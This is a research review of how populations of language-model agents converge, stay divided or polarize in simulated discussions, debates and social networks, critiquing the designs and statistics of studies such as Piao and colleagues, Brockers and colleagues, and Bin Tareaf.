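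Yang applied the slope-and-bias test to newer models and a wider range of claims, and argues that Chuang and colleagues conflated the averaging of opinions on debatable claims with the pull of a model's own prior on settled facts. That criticism is partly misplaced, because Chuang and colleagues studied only topics with a known answer and named this as a limitation. Yang's results do narrow their conclusion, though, since the pull toward accuracy didn't extend to the debatable claims Yang tested, and some models showed little or none of it even on settled facts.

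### Agreement with whatever the statement says

A population can also converge on agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) avoided factual questions by using the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Each population of 140 agents discussed one of two statements, either that it is still the same ship or that it is completely different. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion and another decided whether to accept, reject or ignore the argument. An agent's opinion could move by one step on a seven-point scale.

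When opinions started evenly spread or split between the two extremes, populations of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B ended up agreeing with whichever statement they discussed. A fixed opinion about the ship doesn't explain this result, because nobody can consistently accept both statements, although someone could reject both by saying that the ship has partly changed.

Comparing the wordings separates two effects. Let f₁ be the final mean agreement with a statement and f₂ the final mean agreement with its opposite, from populations that both start at 0. Then

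effect of content = (f₁ − f₂) ÷ 2 and effect of agreement = (f₁ + f₂) ÷ 2

In Chuang and colleagues' agents without confirmation bias, the effects of content and agreement were 0.93 toward the truth and −0.41, respectively, so they leaned toward disagreeing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training prepares models to refute falsehoods more than to endorse truths, which would produce the same asymmetry. In Cau and colleagues' evenly spread populations, most of the effect was agreement. Wording can therefore bias a population in either direction.

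**Prior opinion or one-sided persuasion**

The preprint by Cau and colleagues partly attributed the convergence to sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with others. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), instead describes agents as accepting a peer's opinion more readily when it is more favourable to the statement. This fits the Mistral agents, which usually accepted favourable opinions and resisted unfavourable ones. But in the evenly spread populations, Llama agents accepted almost any opinion.

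One-sided persuasion can produce a slope near 0, just as prior pull does, but it requires an agent arguing for the favoured side. Cau and colleagues came close to testing this with populations in which every agent disagreed at first, 101 of them strongly. Llama populations kept disagreeing, as expected under one-sided persuasion. Mistral populations still reached agreement, which looks more like prior pull. The update rule could also have contributed if rejecting an argument moved an agent one step away from the speaker, as in a later study by some of the same researchers. A mildly disagreeing agent could then have become neutral by rejecting an argument from an agent that disagreed more strongly.

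That later study, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 100 agents on networks with different degrees of segregation. Its first version, from April 2026, coined the term "agreement drift" for the finding that when agents with opposing views met, they moved toward agreeing with the statement more often than away from it. To test whether this was just a majority effect, the researchers swapped which side held the majority. Except in fully segregated networks, a 70% majority of agreeing Llama agents brought the population to consensus within about 20 to 30 rounds. A 70% majority of disagreeing agents became dominant but never reached full consensus. The drift did not overcome a 90% disagreeing majority, where the few agreeing agents had little effect.

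Every population discussed the claim that the ship is the same, so swapping the majority doesn't show whether the models tend to agree with claims in general or favour this particular answer. Either would produce the same drift. The finding may also be less general than the April version suggested, which had one run per configuration and reported a stronger drift for Gemma than for Llama. The revised version has ten runs per configuration, describes Gemma as largely static unless agents know their neighbours' opinions, and emphasises the differences between models.

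### Estimating several biases together

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) estimates influence and three biases in one statistical model. Two agents discussed each of twelve topics for five rounds, starting from every combination of five opinions between −2 and +2. After each round, the researchers asked for both agents' opinions without adding the question to the conversation. They calculated the average answer from the probabilities of the five options, which avoids most sampling noise.

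In simplified form, the expected change in agent i's opinion is

Δxᵢ = a₁(xⱼ − xᵢ) + a₂(p − xᵢ) + a₃(2 − xᵢ) + a₄(x₁(0) − xᵢ)

The terms represent the other agent's influence and three biases: a pull toward the model's opinion p (topic bias), toward full agreement (agreement bias), and toward the first speaker's opening opinion (anchoring bias). Only the second speaker has the anchoring term, and all four effects can fade over the rounds.

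Reversing the statement changes the sign of p but leaves full agreement at +2. Suppose both agents are at 0, p is 1.5, a₂ and a₃ are both 0.2, and there is no anchoring. The expected change is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 with the original wording and −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 with the reversed wording. Comparing different starting pairs identifies the other agent's influence. If both agents start at +2, for example, neither can move the other, so any movement must have another cause.

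In all six models, topic bias alone explained more of the opinion changes than any other single term. The fitted values of p broadly matched the models' solo opinions. They were near the scientific consensus on topics such as climate change and closer to 0 on matters of taste. Agreement bias was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, negative in Qwen2.5 7B, and near zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In GPT-4o mini and Grok, the estimated effect of the other agent tended to exceed topic bias. Brockers and colleagues note that this partly reflects how little those agents moved, and Grok agents barely got closer to each other.

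Training on new data gave more direct evidence that the pull comes from the model. The researchers trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages expressing a different level of agreement. The fitted attractors shifted in the corresponding direction. Only the version trained on strong disagreement had an attractor on the disagreeing side when agents started on that side.

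The topic term captures movement that doesn't depend on the partner's position, but exchanging arguments may still trigger that movement. The study didn't test this, because it had no condition in which agents reconsidered the topic alone for five rounds.

**Opinions outside the starting range.** Averaging cannot move an opinion above the highest starting value or below the lowest. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used this fact to argue that each agent has a hidden opinion. Three agents repeatedly estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses, and the probability of the correct one often rose above every agent's first estimate. Noise can also cause this. Each run recorded 18 estimates of that probability, 15 of them after the first round. If all 18 were independent random draws, the highest would come after the first round in 83% of runs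 (15/18).

Adding a hidden opinion for each agent improved the fit to the original data for all three models, but the test on runs left out of the fitting is more informative. On those runs, the hidden opinions raised the explained share of the changes from about 5% to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B, made no useful difference for Qwen3 32B, and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

### Checks for a new study

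| Study | What the researchers varied | What they could separate | What they could not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | wording, and starting opinions on one topic | accuracy from the effect of wording | poor adoption of personas from later movement |
| Cau and colleagues | wording, starting opinions, model | agreement from content | prior pull from the effects of the update rule |
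| *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* | side of the majority, network, model | drift from the size of the majority | agreement from content |
| Brockers and colleagues | wording, starting opinions, model | influence from three biases | private reconsideration from discussion |
| Yang | starting mean, claim, model | averaging from prior pull | private reconsideration from discussion |

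A new study can combine these designs:

- **Elicit the solo opinion first**, with both wordings and without a persona. Then measure the agents' opening opinions after assigning their personas. Brockers and colleagues found that some models didn't adopt extreme stances even before the discussion began.
- **Vary the start** widely, and include unanimous groups on each side. If a unanimous group moves toward the solo opinion, neither averaging nor one-sided persuasion by its members explains it.
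- **Reverse the wording** in separate populations, so that agents never see both versions. Where possible, add a numerical question with a known answer in mid-scale.
- **Change the model** while keeping everything else the same. If the final opinion changes with the model and matches each model's solo opinion, the personas and the network are unlikely to be the main cause.
- **Repeat the slope test without messages**, with agents reconsidering their opinions in every round. If the slope is 0.2 with and without discussion, other agents added little to the movement of the mean. If it is 0.9 without discussion and 0.2 with it, the discussion triggered or amplified the pull.

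Widely spaced starts also make the slope more precise. Suppose final means vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With five runs from each of the four starting means in the invented example, the slope's standard error is about 0.05. If the four starts were instead evenly spaced between −0.1 and +0.1, the standard error would be 0.3, too large to distinguish averaging from a substantial pull toward the model's prior.

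## What discussion groups and debates have shown

When language-model agents talk in small groups where everyone hears everyone else, they usually come to agree or keep the answers they started with. A few studies report that like-minded agents became more extreme, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for convergence.

### A direct test of group polarization

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* modelled its test on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Each group had four agents with initial ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, for a mean of +1.5. They discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave an individual rating. The researchers tested 24 configurations with different wordings of the instructions, eight each for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B.

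The mean fell by 0.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across configurations, whereas group polarization would have raised it. The 95% interval, about −0.33 to +0.15, excludes the shifts of 0.28 and 0.48 that Moscovici and Zavalloni found on a scale of the same length. The effect still occurs in people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), members of one-sided human groups moved 0.32 points further from the midpoint of a seven-point scale during discussion, compared with only 0.04 points for members of two-sided groups.

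The null result may be due to how little the agents talked. The average run had 2.5 speaking turns for four agents, so in many runs some agents never spoke. Telling agents to say what they really thought raised the average to 6.2 turns, but the final mean was only 0.09 points higher than without the instruction. That estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, so longer discussions could still have an effect as large as the one in people.

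The evidence that the agents compromised is stronger. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final mean was between 1 and 2, and 69% of individual ratings ended in that range, compared with half at the start. In earlier runs used to choose the settings, groups with the same starting ratings moved 0.58 points toward the centre. The instruction to reach agreement can't fully explain the compromise, because Moscovici and Zavalloni's students also had to agree and still became more extreme.

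The researchers assigned the initial ratings, so an agent that never fully adopted a rating of 3 would look as if discussion had moderated it. Every condition included discussion, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from drift that would have happened without it. The groups also leaned in only one direction on one question, so the study could have missed an effect that depends on the side. Gabbay and colleagues found such an effect in people, who shifted on only one side of a betting question. Compromise is the most likely explanation for these groups, but the study provides little evidence about longer discussions or other questions.

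### Studies that report movement toward an extreme

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had Llama 3.2 agents with American party affiliations debate four political topics, ten times each. Each debate had ten rounds plus opening and closing statements. A second model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7. Two agents from the same party showed no general movement away from neutral. When a neutral agent joined them, attitudes intensified in three of eight combinations of party and topic: Republicans on illegal immigration, and Democrats on gun violence and abortion.

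Three out of eight combinations is close to what chance would produce. Bandaru and colleagues looked for average scores that moved away from neutral over the rounds, and their criterion included no significance test. If no agent had a real trend, both party members would still move outward about a quarter of the time, or in two of eight combinations. The party members also had instructions to win over the neutral agent, so their stronger statements may have been advocacy. Private ratings and a condition in which agents wrote alone would help distinguish advocacy from a change of opinion.

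An earlier study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. Agents rated their own attitudes, and members of the same party became more moderate as they talked. They moved toward the position of an agent with no party, which the researchers used to represent the model's own bias. Fine-tuning the model could change that bias. This is good evidence of prior pull, and it suggests that whether like-minded agents become more moderate or more extreme depends partly on the model's own opinion.

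*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reports that agents polarized in echo chambers. It first describes polarization as division between groups with extreme stances, but the outcome in its experiments is that agents become biased toward extreme stances. Like the extremity index, that outcome doesn't distinguish agents gathering at one extreme from agents splitting between two.

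*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that, on moral dilemmas, pairs and groups of three were more willing than single agents to accept harm to some people for a greater total benefit. This is a choice shift, and it counts as group polarization only if the single agents already leaned that way.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 discussions of 50 controversial statements with three models. Agents playing people rated each statement on a five-point scale over seven rounds, in groups of four similar people or seven people who were more varied, with or without an AI assistant. An assistant told to be neutral changed average ratings by 0.123 points in the similar groups and 0.069 in the varied ones. Grisold and Schneider attribute the difference to similar people pushing each other away from neutral and the assistant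 pulling them back, but they did not measure whether like-minded agents reinforced each other's views.

The index is the absolute difference between the average final ratings with and without the assistant. It shows neither the direction of the change nor whether groups without the assistant moved at all. Calculating the signed shift G for the groups without the assistant would test the claim directly.

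### Hostile words and stable positions

Agents can sound divided in a debate while their answers hardly change. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three agents debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, with four or five turns per debate. The committees used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mix of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. On each turn, the speaker received instructions to seek common ground (friendly), instructions to challenge every position (hostile), or no instructions about tone (neutral). Agents reported their current answer to the question and, separately, how much they agreed with the message they were answering.

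The table gives the results for two-agent debates.

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly tone | Strong agreement, hostile tone | Leaning toward disagreement, hostile tone | Turns with a changed answer, all tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Models from one family | 81.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| Models from different developers | 70.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

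Tone strongly affected how much agreement the agents expressed, and labels from a separate model that read only the text mostly matched the agents' own. But over whole debates, including those with three agents, 92–97% of final answers were the same as the initial ones. An index based on expressed disagreement would therefore show a split that is not present in the answers.

Part of this stability may come from initial agreement. Even with no tone instruction, agents strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they received, so many had little reason to change. Qian therefore reran 300 exchanges in the mixed committees, privately instructing one agent to oppose its partner's main conclusion. The partner then leaned toward disagreement in 76% of replies, up from 26% in the original debates, but it changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% originally, a difference well within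 chance.

Opposition had a subtler effect on Qwen agents, which rated their own earlier reasoning 5.54 out of 7 after reading the opposing argument and 6.76 after reading neutral filler text of similar length. Inkling's rating hardly changed. Qwen gave its chosen answer a probability of 46% when it saw only the question and 93% once its own answer was in the conversation. Much of the stability may therefore come from agents rereading what they have already said.

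These results concern dispersion. They suggest that debate preserves the agents' initial agreement or disagreement, at least when all the agents have the same information. They don't test group polarization, because many of the survey answers have no order.

### Near-unanimity and effective voters

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger convergence among small models. Three copies of the same model answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral values and safety, then debated for three rounds. They debated 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. As a control, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

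| Model | Unanimous after 12 rounds, debate | Unanimous after 12 rounds, alone | Effective voters after 3 rounds, debate | Effective voters after 3 rounds, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 36.8% | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 35.9% | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 97.5% | 35.4% | 1.07 | 1.27 |

The unanimity figures cover questions on which the agents disagreed at first. Together with the matched control, these figures are good evidence that reading other agents' answers caused the agents to converge.

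**Effective voters.** The last two columns cover all questions with a known answer. They show how many independent voters would be as useful as the three agents for correcting errors by majority vote:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. The formula gives the effective number of observations, with three agents per run. There are three effective voters if the agents' errors are independent (ρ = 0) and one if the agents are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). A value of 1.07 effective voters means a correlation of about 0.90.

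Debate caused only part of this loss. Agents working alone amounted to only 1.27 to 1.62 effective voters, because copies of one model tend to find the same questions easy or hard. The effect of debate is clearer on questions on which the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, there were 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters on these questions with debate and 1.70 to 2.10 without it.

Accuracy rose little despite the extra agreement. Compared with a majority vote on the first answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by an inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than in the control.

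When a question has a right answer, agents can agree without influencing each other because each has found it, and researchers can check whether they agree on an error. Unanimity on an opinion question can't be interpreted this way because there is no correct answer. Without one, ρ, the correlation between agents' errors, can't be calculated, so the number of effective voters is undefined. ρ also does not measure agreement. If three agents choose three different wrong answers, all three count as wrong, which raises ρ even though they hold different positions.

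On questions without a right answer, which are more relevant to polarization, debate among Qwen agents raised the rate of unanimity over the control by 34 percentage points on public policy and 37 on moral trade-offs. Opinions became less dispersed, but the original disagreement was probably shallow, because the agents had no personas and their first answers differed only through sampling at a temperature of 1. Qian's agents were mostly larger models that reasoned before answering, which may be why they moved less.

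Random copying could explain much of which answer won. On questions with a right answer, groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous chose the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. If agents copied each other at random, that figure would eventually be 67%, and higher among groups that agree quickly. But the agents responded to more than each other's answers. On questions about values, a peer's reasoning had about twice as much influence as its final answer alone, though reasoning usually reveals the answer too.

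Two other studies report strong agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared model groups with human groups. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between agents using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to agree. The semantic similarity of final positions averaged 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. Without a baseline score for opposing texts, these averages don't show how much the agents agreed.

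### Agreement when agents want different outcomes

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, gave agents a reason to disagree. In each game, 36 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half earned £0.20 for agreement on red and £0.15 for agreement on blue, and the other half earned the reverse. No agent earned anything unless all 36 agreed. Agents could see only their network neighbours' colours, but in one condition they could send messages to the whole population.

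The table shows how many of 30 games ended in consensus on networks with a few highly connected agents.

| Model | Messages to everyone | Messages to neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 30 | 28 |

The two larger Qwen models sent no messages when they could write to everyone, so their zeros in that column don't show that open discussion failed. Letting Mistral Large agents also write privately to one neighbour reduced the number of games that reached consensus from 28 to 13.

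GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when the network consisted of nine tight groups of four. It reached consensus in 18 of 30 games when agents could message their neighbours, and in none when they couldn't. Agents that follow their local majority can get stuck in this kind of network, because once a group agrees, most of each member's neighbours already share its choice.

As another control, Jones and colleagues simulated agents that chose colours at random. When agents could message their neighbours, most of the open models formed connected single-colour groups no larger than those of the random agents. The lasting divisions in this game show that agents chose different colours, but not that they held opposing opinions or moved away from each other, since every agent preferred agreement on either colour to no agreement.

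### When groups converged, stayed divided or became more extreme

Groups converged most reliably when they consisted of copies of one model that had no assigned stance and could read all the other answers. A shared reward for agreement also helped some models converge if they could write to everyone or follow their neighbours' choices. In Okawa's spin model, even a weak shared bias can lead to near-unanimity when noise is low.

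Disagreement lasted when something other than the discussion maintained it. In the colour game, rival payoffs and limited communication together did this. In the study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, committed personas kept supporters and opponents apart in only some models. In Qian's debates, agents were slow to abandon an answer they had already stated, and their partners had no new information to offer.

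Groups moved most clearly toward an extreme when some agents, or the language model itself, already leaned that way. In the study by Berjawi and colleagues, biased agents drew neutral ones toward the top of the scale faster than a Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted. Yang's agents moved to an extreme on settled facts because the language model's own opinion was extreme. Neither result shows like-minded agents making one another more extreme.

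A better test of that effect would use several questions, groups leaning toward each side, several turns per agent, and a private-writing control. If results varied between runs as much as they did in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, detecting a shift of 0.3 points would take about 56 runs per condition.

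## What simulated social networks have shown

In a simulated social network, each agent reads messages from only some of the others, as determined by a feed or a set of ties. In some simulations, agents can change their ties. Several studies report lasting camps, which small discussion groups rarely form unless researchers assign opposing stances. Most of these studies built in something that favours division, such as a feed that hides opinions far from an agent's own or an update rule that can push agents' opinions apart.

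### Agents that chose their own contacts

The main report of spontaneous polarization is *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The study simulated 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussing party support, gun control or an abortion ban in the United States. Agents had no persona apart from a starting opinion on a five-point scale. At first, 40% were neutral, and on each side 20% leaned moderately and 10% strongly.

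In every round, an agent read the opinion and reasons of one of its contacts and said whether it would enjoy talking further. If it declined, the software gave it a random new partner. The agent then wrote a message to persuade its partner, read the messages it had received, and again chose one of the five opinions.

The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on party support, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the remaining agents formed a left-leaning camp and a smaller right-leaning one. By the end, 48.5% to 88.3% of interactions were between agents from the same camp.

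Piao and colleagues measured polarization as extremity, which is almost certain to rise when so many agents start at neutral. If every agent picked one of the five options at random, the index would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 and the neutral share would drop to 20%. The result for party support is close to what random choice would produce, while the results for abortion and gun control go well beyond it.

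To find out why the left-leaning camp was larger, Piao and colleagues paired agents that held the same opinion. After one exchange, some right-leaning agents switched to the left, but no left-leaning agents switched to the right. They then added a self-check that made agents redo inconsistent messages and implausible changes of opinion. With the check, the two camps were about equal in size, and the researchers conclude that interaction, rather than the model's own bias, caused the polarization. But the check also made opinions harder to change. More than 60% of opinion updates triggered at least one retry, and an agent that kept failing had to skip the step. This probably helped preserve the population's initial even balance between left and right.

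The paper also reports an echo-chamber effect because agents became more extreme after hearing more extreme members of their own camp, but simple averaging of opinions would produce the same movement. The evidence that agents moved away from opponents is even weaker, because only 0.8–2.1% of agents did so, and random variation could plausibly explain so few cases.

In the most informative test, which changed the network, one camp grew to about 75% of the population when agents kept their original contacts throughout or met random partners every round. The choice of contacts therefore seems to have sustained the second camp. The outcome also depended on the topic. Within ten rounds, all agents came to strongly disagree with the claim that the Earth is flat.

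### Fixed networks with a like-minded feed

*Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigned agents their ties instead of letting them choose. It placed 50 GPT-4o mini agents on a small-world network (tight clusters joined by a few long links), a scale-free network (a few agents with very many ties) or a random network. Personas specified age, education and personality, and opinions started evenly spread from −2 to +2. For 30 days, agents read their neighbours' opinions and then updated their own. The feed showed only opinions within two points of the agent's own, half the scale, so strong supporters and strong opponents never saw each other's opinions directly.

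The table gives the change in each index from start to finish. Neighbour disagreement is half the average squared gap between an agent's opinion and those of its neighbours.

| Network | Variance, Friedkin–Johnsen | Variance, bounded confidence | Variance, language models | Neighbour disagreement, language models | Neighbour correlation, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | −0.24 | −0.22 | +0.58 | −0.19 | +0.40 |
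| Scale-free | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.58 | −0.47 | +0.67 |
| Random | −0.22 | 0.00 | +0.94 | +0.16 | +0.49 |

The language-model agents' opinions moved further apart on all three networks, while opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model moved closer together. Wang and colleagues conclude that small-world and scale-free networks foster echo chambers and that random networks resist them. Their results don't support the claim about random networks, because variance rose most on the random network and the correlation between neighbours' opinions rose more there than on the small-world network.

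The claim is based on the 0.16 increase in neighbour disagreement. That index roughly equals the variance when neighbours' opinions are unrelated, so it would have risen by about 0.94 if neighbours had not become more alike. Segregation therefore increased on the random network as well.

Wang and colleagues report that the echo-chamber effect also appeared without the feed, so the feed can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison has no margins of error, so it is unclear how much the differences between networks would vary from run to run. In another test, when the researchers showed polarized agents an opposing argument, extreme opinions became less common, which suggests that these agents were not repelled by their opponents.

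### An update rule that includes repulsion

In the simulations of Donkers and Ziegler, a language model writes the posts and estimates the position expressed in each post that an agent reads. A formula then changes the agent's opinion:

Δx = tanh[d × (d² − σ²)]

Here d is the agent's opinion minus the position it perceived in the post, and σ is its tolerance for disagreement. The agent moves toward the post when |d| is smaller than σ and away from it when |d| is larger. With σ = 1, an agent at +0.5 that reads a neutral post drops to +0.14. If the post is at −0.7, the agent rises to +0.98. The full model also reduces the tolerance of agents with strong opinions when they read a moderate post from their own side.

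Donkers and Ziegler found that completely segregated networks limited extreme polarization, while moderately integrated networks encouraged it. They say this challenges the idea that echo chambers cause extremism. The formula largely explains the result, since agents that never meet opponents have little to repel them. Yang found no repulsion in five recent language models, so the simulation is better evidence of what a theory of human judgement implies than of how language models behave.

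The same caution applies to the finding that polarized agents wrote with more emotion, more emphasis on group identity and less uncertainty, because the prompt told agents with opinions beyond ±0.7 to write that way. In a study with 122 people, readers noticed the difference, which was about 1.5 standard deviations for emotion. The polarized setting also influenced participants' opinions in a way the formula did not capture.

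### Personality in 991 runs

Bin Tareaf took the opposite approach and let the language model update every opinion. The study's 991 runs covered 162 conditions and six models, mostly with 100 agents per run. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and most of its conditions had eight runs. Each agent's persona described its levels of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conditions differed in the average level of a trait or in how much it varied among agents.

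The six polarization measures were variance, extremity, bimodality, assortativity, closure (the E-I index with its sign reversed) and the share of replies between opposing sides. The table shows four of them, with opinions on a scale from −3 to +3. Each value is the baseline plus the reported difference.

| Population | Variance | Extremity | Closure | Replies between opposing sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
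| Baseline | 1.26 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 17% |
| Highly agreeable | 0.80 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 5% |
| Highly neurotic | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.47 | 18% |
| Nearly uniform personalities | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 4% |
| Very varied personalities | 1.58 | 1.39 | 0.31 | 18% |
| Personalities based on human norms | 0.48 | 1.63 | 0.83 | 3% |

Agreeable agents converged on a more extreme position, as in EXTREME AGREEMENT. Neurotic agents stayed divided, and one run shown in the paper ended with a 51:49 split on gun control. The population based on human norms was the most closed. Its norms came from 320,128 volunteers who were not a representative sample, so the result is weak evidence about real societies.

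Varied personalities raised dispersion but lowered segregation, so Bin Tareaf concludes that a single polarization score can support opposite conclusions about the same population. That is right, but much of the change in closure comes from one side becoming larger. If a share p of agents is on one side and ties are unrelated to opinion, closure is about (2p − 1)². An 80:20 split gives 0.36, the baseline value, and a split of roughly 95:5 gives 0.83, the value for the population based on human norms.

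Assortativity, which accounts for camps of unequal size, averaged −0.02 in the main model, and no condition moved it by more than 0.024. Bin Tareaf lists it as a failed measure because it did not distinguish the conditions, but a more natural interpretation is that it correctly showed that the agents' follow ties were almost unrelated to their opinions.

The replies provide better evidence of segregation. Highly agreeable agents sent 25 of 598 replies to opponents, compared with 72 of 435 at baseline, although the number of opposing pairs fell by only 17%. Bin Tareaf infers that agents could have answered opponents but didn't. To confirm this, the study would need to compare the replies with the posts that agents saw, since they may not have seen their opponents' posts.

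Sarle's bimodality coefficient rose by 0.12 in both the agreeable population and the one based on human norms. Both populations had converged, so the increase is probably the false positive that the coefficient produces when most agents cluster on one side.

Removing opinion similarity from the feed formula hardly changed the results. Of 36 differences from baseline, 33 kept their sign, and the rank correlation with the original differences was 0.975, so the like-minded feed didn't create the contrasts between personalities. The correlation was lower, at 0.73, in the runs without reminders in the private opinion question.

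The first experiments used only gun control and immigration. When Bin Tareaf repeated them with six topics, the largest effects remained, but five other effects reversed direction. Personality affected opinions on immigration much less than on the other topics, so a study of immigration alone would have found little effect of personality.

The effects of single traits mostly did not carry over from one model to another. High neuroticism raised variance by 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.07 in Qwen2.5-14B, but lowered it by 1.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. Uniform personalities reduced variance in the first two models and barely changed it in the third.

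The evidence was stronger for an interaction between openness and agreeableness. Raising openness increased variance from 0.53 to 1.38 among disagreeable Llama agents but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 among agreeable ones. This interaction was statistically significant in three of the four models whose agents adopted their assigned personalities well enough. The estimate for the main model is fragile, since it stayed significant in only three of nine checks that each left out one combination of traits.

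In all 162 conditions, agents saw other agents' posts before answering. The study therefore shows that personality affects the final distribution of opinions, but not how much of that effect depends on interaction. An agent with a neurotic persona might give more extreme answers even without seeing any posts.

The study also tested whether less polarized populations perform worse as groups. No polarization measure predicted lower accuracy on factual estimates. Populations with more replies between opponents were more accurate, but within a single condition the link was too weak to be conclusive.

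### Two simulations based on real political data

*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) modelled the 2022 Italian election. Each of 100 agents supported one of four coalitions, in proportions taken from Twitter data, and started with its coalition's positions on immigration, nuclear energy, civil rights and a basic-income scheme. The agents were copies of Llama 2 70B or Llama 3.2 3B. They began with ties to no one or to everyone, and saw either random posts or mainly popular ones from accounts they followed. At the end of each of 21 simulated days, active agents updated their opinions on the topics they had discussed.

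The researchers ran each of eight configurations ten times, and opinions generally drifted toward neutral in all eight, with some exceptions. In one configuration shown in detail, for example, supporters of the centrist Third Pole moved to full approval on civil rights while the other coalitions stayed where they were. Composta and colleagues take the general drift as support for the view that opinions stabilize rather than polarize unless researchers explicitly model cognitive biases.

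This is weaker evidence against polarization than it seems, because some coalitions started at the end of the scale. The centre-left, for example, strongly supported civil rights, so its agents could move only toward neutral, and even random changes would have moved them that way. The runs that began without ties don't solve this problem, because their agents still read posts.

The simulation also gives little information about segregation. Agents almost never unfollowed anyone. When the feed was based on follow ties, the smaller model's share of replies within each coalition had a median correlation of 0.85 with the real data. But each correlation used only four coalitions, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

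In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) required agents to drop one contact from time to time and choose a new one from a short list, guided by their own past posts. In a first experiment about COVID-19 vaccines, most agents started near neutral. ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents moved toward a shared positive view. But Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts even for agents assigned an anti-vaccine opinion, so its populations may never have contained opposing sides.

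The main experiments started from the posts and ties of about 1,000 real users in each of three datasets, on vaccines, the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election. Five models ran five times each. On most measures, the simulated networks resembled the real ones more closely than an equation-based model did. Changes of opinion were harder to reproduce. Among real users who changed their stance, the best model predicted the new stance 45.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

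Modularity fell faster in the vaccine network when users changed contacts more often, so replacing ties can also dissolve communities. Modularity ended at 0.745 when the software suggested users with the most similar posts as new contacts, and at 0.689 when it suggested random users.

Gu and colleagues also report that recommending friends of friends increased "stance polarization". Their index is the absolute difference between the share of posts in favour and the share against. EQUAL CAMPS would score 0 and a unanimous population would score 1, so the result means that the population became more one-sided. This is closer to what "polarization" means in physics than in politics.

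In another test, researchers showed the agents negative news about vaccines, and the average opinion became more favourable. They suggest that the pro-vaccine majority responded by defending its view. A pull toward the model's own opinion would produce the same result.

### Do agents split on their own?

In another recent study, by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, populations that started neutral did not split spontaneously. They divided only after the researchers added committed personas or group labels. Differences in study design may explain much of the apparent conflict with the findings of Piao and colleagues.

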